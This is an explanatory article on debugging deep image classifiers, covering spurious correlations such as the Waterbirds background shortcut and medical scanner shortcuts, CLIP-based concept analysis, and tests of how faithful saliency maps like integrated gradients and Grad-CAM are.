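# Debugging Deep Vision Models with Multi-Modal Explanations

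## What is debugging a vision network, and what is a multi-modal explanation?

Debugging a vision network means finding out why an image-recognition system makes particular mistakes, and then correcting them. The system is a deep neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns the pixels of an image into an answer such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers don't write the rules it follows. They collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the millions of numbers that govern the arithmetic) until its answers match the labels. So when the network makes a mistake, engineers usually can't trace it to a faulty line of code, and they can't easily find the cause by reading the weights.

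Multi-modal explanations, one attempt at a remedy, combine images with language, either in what they show a person or in how researchers compute them. Highlighting part of a photograph can show where the evidence for one answer was, but people need words to name the property that mattered, such as "water in the background", and to ask whether it causes problems in thousands of other photographs.

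### Encoder, head and embedding

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) treats such a classifier as an encoder followed by a head, or f(x) = head(encoder(x)). The encoder turns the image's pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The head turns the embedding into a score for every label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

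The classifier in the study is a ResNet18, a common design. Its embedding has 512 numbers, and it has 10 labels. The head is a single linear layer. For each label, it multiplies the 512 numbers by 512 weights and adds up the products, so almost all of the network's complexity is in the encoder.

An embedding can be pictured as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Images that the network treats alike lie near each other in this space, though the individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Where the encoder stops and the head begins is partly a matter of choice. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) allow the split at any layer.

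The division matters for debugging because either part can fail on its own. Suppose a network mislabels a duck standing on grass. If the embedding has lost the duck's bill and feet, no change to the head will recover them. If the embedding preserves them but the head gives more weight to the grass, a new head may fix the error.

### A bird classifier that uses the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to produce one particular fault. They took photographs of birds and labelled seabirds (gulls, pelicans, albatrosses) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as "waterbird", and all other birds as "landbird". Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water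 and 95% of the landbirds on land. Bird type and background give four groups of very unequal size. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

A classifier that ignored the bird altogether and went by the scenery would be right on about 95% of images mixed in these proportions. That makes a high average score nearly worthless as evidence that the network recognises birds. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the group where it did worst, a figure known as worst-group accuracy. A version that they stopped after one pass through the training data averaged 93.8% and got just 6.7% of its worst group right, which is close to what pure reliance on scenery would produce. The longer-trained network evidently uses the bird as well, only not enough. (The test images have balanced backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues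 weighted the group scores by each group's share of the training set, so the averages describe a world as lopsided as the training data.)

A low score on a rare group may mean that the network relies on the background, or that 56 examples are too few to learn from. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested for reliance on the background more directly, using a similar classifier. They placed every bird in their training set against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, and then tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. The network gave 97% of these empty scenes the label of the animal that had appeared against that background in training.

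Waterbirds is artificial and has flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels, which implies that some of the original labels were wrong. Researchers still use the dataset because they know in advance what fault to look for, so they can check whether a debugging method finds it. For example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a harsher test, in which the training set contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

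### Concepts, spurious correlations and error slices

In this field, a concept is a property a person can name, such as "wheels", "ears" or "water background". A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

Applying the word "proper" requires human judgement. Real ducks spend much of their time on water, and a birdwatcher looking at a distant shape would sensibly take the lake into account. The correlation counts as spurious in Waterbirds because the task is to classify the bird, wherever it is. Pahde and colleagues meet the same difficulty in medicine, where some image artefacts, such as a scanner's watermark, have nothing to do with the patient, while others, such as a dermatologist's pen marks on the skin, have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis. In their best-known example, band-aids appear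 mostly next to harmless lesions in collections of skin photographs, and networks have learned to treat a band-aid as a sign that the lesion is benign, which puts a patient with a melanoma and a band-aid in real danger.

Faults of this kind produce error slices, which are groups of images that share a describable property and on which the model does markedly worse. *Domino* (2022), a method for finding such groups, requires a slice to be both underperforming and coherent. Without coherence the definition would be trivial to meet, since the set of all misclassified images has an accuracy of zero. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes a slice as a combination of attributes and values, such as "bird type = waterbird, background = land". It also discards any slice with fewer than ten images, because a pattern in so few may not recur.

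The slices in Waterbirds are known in advance because its creators pasted in the backgrounds and recorded them. Chen and colleagues point out that most evaluation datasets lack such detailed annotations, so someone has to discover the relevant attributes first.

### Five stages of debugging

Programmers distinguish a failure, the wrong behaviour that somebody observes, from the fault that causes it. The same distinction applies to networks and divides debugging into five stages.

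1. Noticing a failure. For the bird classifier this means scoring the four groups separately, since an overall 97.3% gives no cause for alarm.
2. Locating it. The fault may lie in the encoder or in the head, or an engineer may trace it to a concept, here the background. The usual name for this stage is fault localisation.
3. Explaining it. A good account connects the fault to the failures. Waterbirds in the training set nearly always had water behind them, so water raises the score for "waterbird", and a gull in a forest goes without that help.
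4. Repairing it. An engineer might add photographs of waterbirds on land, or alter the training procedure. Sagawa and colleagues did the latter, with a method that minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst.
5. Checking the repair. This means running the same tests before and after, and looking for new damage.

It is easy to misjudge whether a repair has worked. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass, their method reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 6.7% for standard training. Average accuracy was 93.2% with their method and 93.8% with standard training, so anyone who compared only the averages would have concluded that the repair had made the network slightly worse. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes measuring how useful an explanation was by the difference in test performance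 before and after the repair. For a fault like this one, the result depends heavily on which performance figure is used.

Locating a fault also does not settle how to repair it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) criticises earlier evaluations for accepting only one correct repair per fault, and searches for other patches that work. For the bird classifier, new photographs and a new training objective are both reasonable responses to the same diagnosis.

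Pahde and colleagues divide the work differently, into a cycle of four steps: reveal a bias, build a representation of it inside the network, revise the network, and evaluate it again. In the original version, *Reveal to Revise* (2023), the steps repeat until no further weakness turns up. Repeating them makes sense because a network that has stopped relying on one shortcut may still rely on another.

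### How CLIP connects pictures to words

Much of the language in these explanations comes from vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images and text together. The main example is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, and debugging research still relies on it.

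CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Training compares these embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and disregards their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths |a| and |b| gives a value between −1 and 1. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

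At each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions. Of the N × N possible image-caption pairings, only N are genuine. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lower that of the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step involved over a billion pairings. After enough steps, the encoders place a photograph of a gull close to the kind of caption people write for gull photographs.

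CLIP can therefore perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without labelled examples for the task. The user turns each label into a caption, typically "A photo of a [label]". CLIP embeds the image and all the captions, then predicts the label whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. To obtain probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scaling factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. In the following example, a picture of a gull in a forest, the similarities are invented and the probabilities are calculated from them with a factor of 100.

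| Caption | Cosine similarity (invented) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a waterbird | 0.27 | about 95% |
| A photo of a landbird | 0.24 | about 5% |
| A photo of a truck | 0.12 | almost 0% |

A gap of 0.03 has produced a high percentage for one caption. The percentages also depend on which captions are compared. If the same three were compared with a photograph of a teapot, one would still get the highest percentage, even if none of them described it.

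The wording of labels also affects CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that the label "crane" alone is ambiguous, because it could mean the bird or the building machine, and that putting labels into the template "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With further refinements, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching an earlier network trained on the collection's 1.28 million labelled images. CLIP did poorly on satellite pictures, tumour detection and counting objects.

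The captions can also describe concepts other than classes. For example, the same procedure can compare "a bird on water" with "a bird in a forest", which makes CLIP useful for debugging.

### Two meanings of "multi-modal explanation"

Some researchers use "multi-modal explanation" to mean a picture and a sentence shown together. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a system that answers questions about photographs and justifies its answers in both forms. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about a plate of fast food, it answers no, produces a sentence that mentions the hot dog and its toppings, and highlights the hot dog in the image. For the bird classifier, such an explanation might be a photograph with the lake highlighted, captioned with a sentence about water.

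In the other usage, a VLM is a tool for examining a separate vision model, and language is part of the measurement method. Hu and colleagues use CLIP this way to examine a ResNet18 classifier that has never processed a caption. They map the classifier's embeddings into CLIP's space, where they can test whether the embedding of a truck is closer to "metallic" than to "ears". The result may be a number or a table covering hundreds of images, with no highlighted photograph.

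A tool used to debug a network can have faults of its own. Chen and colleagues report about 500 distinct error slices in CLIP on image classification tasks, so a strange result may come from a weakness in CLIP rather than a fault in the network being examined.

Researchers also use the phrase for explanations of models that take several kinds of input, such as video with sound. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha, 2021) surveys that work. The bird classifier takes only images, but its explanation can still be multi-modal in either of the senses above.

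### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bird classifier correctly labels a gull on the ocean, and an accompanying sentence credits the gull's webbed feet. A biologist would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the water. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. That paper is about language software, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the distinction to tasks that combine vision and language.

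Faithfulness matters most for debugging, because the engineer needs to know what the network actually relied on. If the network labels a bird a waterbird because of the ocean behind it, an explanation that mentions the ocean gives a poor reason for the label but shows the engineer what to fix. If the explanation mentions webbed feet instead, the engineer could miss the fault because the label is correct and the reason sounds right.

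Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators trained on human-written explanations as especially prone to this problem. Park and colleagues' system includes such a generator. For one of their datasets, annotators looked at a photograph of somebody doing an activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...". Their answers describe how people recognise the activity, so a generator trained on them is not guaranteed to describe what the network used.

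Asking people to rate explanations will not reveal the difference either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it differs from it somewhere. The practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough to act on for a particular model and set of images.

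## Why are faults in vision networks hard to find?

Debugging ordinary software starts from a description of what the program should do. A payroll program that pays somebody twice, for example, has broken a written rule. There is much less to check an image classifier against, because a label gives the right answer for a picture but not the features that should lead to it.

### No specification of the right features

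Training penalises only wrong answers, so a network incurs no penalty for using the sea around a gull to label the bird a waterbird. In the Waterbirds dataset, learning the background removes most of the penalty, and a large area of blue may be easier to learn than the shape of a bill.

*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) defines a failure as behaviour that is incorrect with respect to the requirements. If the requirements don't mention features, people can disagree about whether there is a fault. Some practitioners interviewed for the paper saw nothing wrong with a model using irrelevant features as long as its predictions were correct, and one stops looking at saliency maps once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy. Others expected a kitchen classifier to use the oven or the fridge.

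The missing specification is hard to write because it can be unclear which features a model should use. One practitioner observed that a bathroom classifier should use the bath, but that a table can stand in a kitchen as well as in a dining room. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) planted a fault in a bird classifier by choosing training photographs in which every gila woodpecker, and no other bird, appeared with a cactus. Even so, they call the relevance of the cactus ambiguous, and gila woodpeckers do nest in cacti.

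Nobody would think to list some of the features a network can use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, contains shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast. A network could separate patients with COVID-19 from the rest partly by how sharp their X-rays are.

### Behaviour spread over millions of weights

The weights are hard to interpret because no single weight holds a rule such as "water means waterbird", and even a small ResNet18 has about 11 million of them. The pixels of a lake affect the final score through thousands of intermediate numbers at once. Changing one weight typically shifts the scores of many images very slightly.

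An engineer might look instead at units (also called neurons), the intermediate numbers a network computes. But training does not push the network to reserve each unit for one property, so a unit may respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a network recognises birds and vehicles, and one of its units has a high value for lakes and car windscreens. An engineer who looks only at bird photographs will think the unit detects water. Switching it off may make the network worse at recognising cars without stopping it from using water to classify birds, because a dozen other units also respond to water. Methods that rank units by their connection to errors have the same problem, since a high rank does not show what a unit responds to.

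### One wrong label, several possible sources

Suppose the bird classifier labels a gull in a forest "landbird". At least four things could have gone wrong.

| Source | What happened | Sensible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Hardly any showed a waterbird in a forest | Collect more of them |
| Training labels | Annotators labelled several forest gulls "landbird" | Correct the labels |
| Encoder | The embedding lost the shape of the bill and feet | Retrain or replace the encoder |
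| Head | The embedding preserves the bill, but the head gives more weight to the trees | Retrain the head |

The output is the same in all four cases. The sources of error also overlap. The encoder and the head may both learn from the same images, so too few images of gulls in forests can cause faults in either. If the wrong label is in the test set, the network's prediction may have been correct.

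Engineers' choices can also introduce faults. Balayn and colleagues (2023) distinguish faults in the architecture, the training settings, the dataset's statistics (such as how many images each class has), its content, and data engineering (how people scale, filter or label the images). Data engineering is easy to overlook because much of it happens before training starts. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* traces a shortcut to a preprocessing step that removes the skull from brain scans. The classifiers relied mostly on volume rather than on fine changes in the brain tissue.

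Engineers can try to separate the sources of a fault by changing one thing at a time. Most of these changes require retraining, which also alters the rest of the network.

### How an average hides a failure

Engineers normally check a network on a validation set, images they hold back from training. They often create this set by splitting one large collection at random. A random split preserves the proportions of the full collection, including any spurious correlation, so a network that relies on the correlation passes the check.

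In the following invented example, a validation set has 1,000 images, and 950 of them have the usual background for their class.

| Background | Images | Accuracy | Expected correct | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 950 | 99% | 940.5 | 9.5 |
| Unusual | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 96.05% | 960.5 | 39.5 |

An overall accuracy of 96.05% can hide poor accuracy on the unusual background. A network that scored 96.05% on both backgrounds would have the same average but be much better. If users took half their photographs against the unusual background, the first network's accuracy would fall to 69.5%. A larger validation set from the same source would not help, because it would only estimate the same average more precisely.

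Scoring the two backgrounds separately would expose the problem, if someone had recorded which background each image has. Even then, 50 images give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either side of that 40%.

The engineer could also look through the 40 or so errors and notice that three-quarters of them share a background. That might well work here because there is only one fault and the background is obvious. It cannot work if the correlation is perfect, because the validation set then contains no images that break it, and the fault produces no errors.

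### Medical classifiers that relied on the scanner or the hospital

Medical imaging offers some clear cases of this problem, partly because hospitals record how they took each image. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network to detect fractures in hip radiographs. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with a fracture higher than a randomly chosen one without. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The network reached 0.78, a moderate result that on its own suggested the network could detect fractures to some extent.

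The scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether staff had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) could also be predicted from the same radiographs. Both correlate with fractures because staff handle patients differently depending on how likely a fracture seems. Hospital variables such as these predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, which was better than the image network did.

To find out what the network had used, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were alike in other respects. Matching patients by age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Matching by all the patient variables, including recent falls and pain, reduced it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables reduced it to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing. Fracture detection models can avoid this fault. An earlier one by Gale and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.99 in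 the same kind of test, though there were fewer variables to match on.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups created a more extreme version of this problem by training classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with positive images largely from figures in scientific publications and negative images from a single American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

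DeGrave and colleagues tested several possible explanations for that drop. Using simpler networks did not help. Neither did changing the labelling scheme or counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They then edited the markers on radiographs that show the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. Swapping in the marker more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

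Testing on data from another hospital is the standard precaution, but it can miss shortcuts that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. If either correlates with the diagnosis at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test. They conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance.

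A shortcut can also be medically related to the disease and still make the classifier useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifier performance dropped when the researchers excluded images with drains. A classifier that looks for the drain recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and may miss those who still need treatment.

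More recent encoders have not removed the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes De Jong and colleagues' evaluation of ten large encoders for tissue slides. For nine of them, the medical centre that supplied a slide could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy. An embedding can contain this information without the head using it, but De Jong and colleagues also linked classification errors to slides from the same centre. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) examines the connection directly by training classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis are increasingly correlated.

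Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, ran a similar experiment with a newer technique that uses laser pulses and ultrasound to map blood in tissue. Their machines were all the same model, but each left its own pattern of noise in the images. After the team corrected the visible artefacts, a network could still distinguish two machines with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 with squares of tissue 3 millimetres wide, about 1% of the image.

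The team then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, varying how often sick patients' scans came from one machine. A network trained on data with a moderate correlation between machine and disease did well on test sets with the same correlation, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. When the correlation in the training data was perfect, the predictions depended entirely on the machine. A network trained on data without the correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets. This was a deliberate experiment and no clinic was using the classifier, but pooling scans from several hospitals could create the same conditions by accident, even if the hospitals all used the same model of scanner.

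### How practitioners look for faults

The two studies by Balayn and colleagues show how people who build vision systems deal with these obstacles. For the 2023 study, they interviewed 18 data scientists and engineers from 17 organisations for about an hour each. The interviewees had varying experience of computer vision. They imagined taking over an intern's classifier, which labelled rooms as kitchens, bedrooms and so on to help blind people understand their surroundings. They received its accuracy, a table of which classes it confused, and some example images, and had to decide whether the classifier was ready to use.

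The training photographs in the scenario came from the web and showed smart, well-lit rooms, whereas users would photograph ordinary homes with simple cameras. Despite this large hint, only two interviewees mentioned that natural changes such as poorer lighting could cause errors. Most began with the confusion matrix and concentrated on visible mistakes. Three-quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed looking for less obvious faults only after the interviewers prompted them.

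The experienced interviewees usually checked the architecture and class sizes first and the content of the images last. Trying another architecture can be quicker than studying thousands of pictures, but this order postpones the step most likely to reveal a spurious correlation. People usually changed something, retrained the model and looked for an improvement without first testing the suspected cause. Only three described a more direct test, such as masking part of an image to see whether the prediction changed.

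They also did not agree on when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind users' safety was at stake, one would have compared the model with existing ones, and others would have let the client decide. Hardly any used debugging methods from the research literature other than saliency maps, mostly because they did not know about the other methods.

People may act differently with a real model than they say they would in an interview about an imaginary one. In the 2022 study, Balayn and colleagues gave 18 practitioners a working classifier for ten bird species and an hour to investigate it. Besides the cactus, the planted faults included recognising hooded mergansers by the presence of water and monk parakeets purely by the colour green. The participants had a tool that combined saliency maps with written lists of features, scores for how often the model used each feature, a search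 function, and notes on what a bird expert would look for.

Participants found 3.5 faults on average, counting half a point for a fault without a suitable repair, and the most successful found seven. Some participants with no computer vision experience found one or none because they did not know where to start. Three very experienced participants found fewer than two because they did not want to look for faults by examining features. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it did not measure how much the explanations contributed.

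Participants investigated classes with many errors and often forgot that a class with high accuracy could depend on the wrong features. They generally did not consider this until the researchers prompted them, though some came across such a class by chance while investigating something else. One participant decided from a few images that the model had a general colour bias, found more images that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for other faults.

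Both groups of practitioners were small, and the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts. Habits may also have changed since 2023. Several interviewees wanted explanations in words as well as pictures, so that they could ask whether a model had learned a particular feature. One wanted to divide 25 mislabelled images of dining rooms into understandable groups, such as dining rooms with a kitchen in the background.

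## What do saliency maps and written reasons show about a single error?

For a single misclassified image, such as a gull in a forest that the bird classifier labelled "landbird", an engineer can get a saliency map, which marks the pixels credited with the prediction, or a written reason. It is harder to tell whether those pixels or that reason contributed to the error.

### How a saliency map assigns credit

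The simplest kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed very slightly:

gradient map = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the score for the chosen class and x is the image. Backpropagation, which training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, also computes this value for every pixel in a single pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source of such maps.

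Because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, it can miss a feature that made a large difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose x is the amount of water in a picture and f(x) is the "waterbird" score. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays there. In a picture with x = 2, a little more or less water doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the water is responsible for the entire score.

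Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline x′, usually a black image. It fades the photograph in from the baseline, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by how far that pixel has moved:

credit for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the network's output, and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral. In the water example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the water a credit of 1, which is the whole score. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

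The choice of baseline affects the map. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the pixel gets no credit. A black baseline would therefore make a cormorant's black feathers look unimportant even if the network relied on them.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with the encoder's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly each feature responds in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aᵏ by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together, and drops negative values:

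αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in the grid. The following invented example has four cells and two feature maps, one that responds to water (weight 0.5) and one that responds to bills (weight 0.2).

| Cell | Water map | Bill map | Grad-CAM value for "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (sky) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right (bill) | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left (lake) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
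| Bottom right (lake) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The map is brightest over the lake. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so the map looks like a blurred patch of colour laid over the photograph. But it still depends on the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

### Where, but not which property

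A linear classifier shows what these methods can reveal in the best case. Suppose a bird classifier has only two inputs and computes its "waterbird" score as

score = 2 × beak + 5 × water

The gradient is the two weights. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the gradient is the same at every step, so each input's credit is its weight multiplied by its value.

| Image | Score | Gradient (beak, water) | Integrated gradients (beak, water) |
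|---|---|---|---|
| Beak = 1, water = 1 | 7 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Beak = 1, water = 0 | 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 0 |

In the first image, integrated gradients attributes 2 of the score's 7 points to beak and 5 to water. An engineer would see that the classifier relies too much on water. The second image has no water, so water's attribution is 0, but the gradient for water is still 5 because adding water would raise the score.

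This diagnosis is easy because the inputs already have names. A real network's inputs are pixels, and a saliency map scores positions in the image. If the map highlights the lake, the network may have used its blue colour, the texture of the ripples, the straight shoreline, or the blurred background. These possibilities need different repairs, but all of them could produce much the same map. Some properties have no specific location. If a network uses the overall sharpness of an X-ray, as with the shortcut in the COVIDx collection, the evidence is spread across the whole image, and a bright patch over the lungs could be mistaken for sound medical reasoning.

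Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own map, which easily finds the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiply it by a map from a sharper method, Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears, but any conclusion that the stripes mattered is still the viewer's guess.

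It is also difficult to judge a map by whether it highlights the right object. Selvaraju and colleagues used maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, and Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. That is useful for finding objects, but in debugging, a faithful map of a classifier that recognizes birds by the water around them should highlight the water and miss the bird. Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't design an empirical test that separated a bad map from a bad model, so they chose a method by its mathematical properties.

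### The 2018 randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a much less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They checked whether a map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. If it doesn't, the map cannot help debug that network.

For the main experiment, they took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output towards the pixels. After each stage, they compared the new saliency map with the original. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

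Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. The striped cat is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because Guided Backpropagation, which adds the fine detail, can produce nearly the same detail for a network with random weights.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed fairly high when the sign of each credit was ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline the photograph itself is a factor in the map, and the bird stays visible even when the gradients are random.

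The second experiment randomised the labels of the training images instead. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who only looked at such a map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

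They compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps. People also expect the evidence to be at a bird's edges, so a map that traces those edges seems right whether or not the network used them.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with integrated gradients, and the rank correlation again fell to around zero once the last layer was random. But the paper suggests that randomising the weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map might then change partly because of this noise, rather than because it had reflected what the original network learned. The paper also notes that the randomisation technique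 matters, although Adebayo and colleagues had tried two distributions of random weights and got identical results.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticizes the version of the test that randomizes layers starting from the output. One problem with this order is that when only the head is random, the encoder still responds strongly to the bird and the lake, and these responses still feed into the score. A faithful map might then keep some of its shape, so similarity at this stage is not clear evidence of a bad method.

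Passing the test also proves fairly little, since a picture of random noise would pass if it changed whenever the weights changed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the existing method of multiplying the gradient by the input, so that the outline of a digit no longer appears when the training labels are random. Removing a misleading outline is an improvement, but it does not show that the network used the remaining pixels.

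Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and finds low similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised. The paper presents this as evidence that the model really uses the highlighted regions. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

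### The 2020 tests with known bugs

A more direct test is to plant a fault and see whether the maps reveal it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues did this with four kinds of fault. In one, the classifier of birds on sky and dogs on bamboo had learned to classify the backgrounds. The others were wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, and test images unlike the training data.

The maps did best on the background. The team scored the output of 15 methods by its similarity to an ideal map that credited only the background and not the animal. A random map scored almost zero. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal, which took account of the map each method produced for the background alone. The lenient comparison may overrate methods that trace the texture of the scenery regardless of the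 network. For example, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 despite failing the test with random weights.

To test wrong labels, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The two were very similar for every method (0.73 to 0.99), so the maps gave little indication of which labels were wrong. This makes sense, because only the label is wrong and the bird is still in the same place. A method that ranks training images by their influence on the network looked more promising in a small trial. With this method, an engineer would have had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a mislabelled image.

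The test with reset weights reproduced the 2018 result on another network, and several related methods failed along with Guided Backpropagation. To test unfamiliar images, the team compared maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothes and one trained on ImageNet. The integrated gradients maps looked fairly similar (0.67), but their rank correlation was about zero. An engineer looking at the second network's maps might not notice that the network had never learned to classify clothes.

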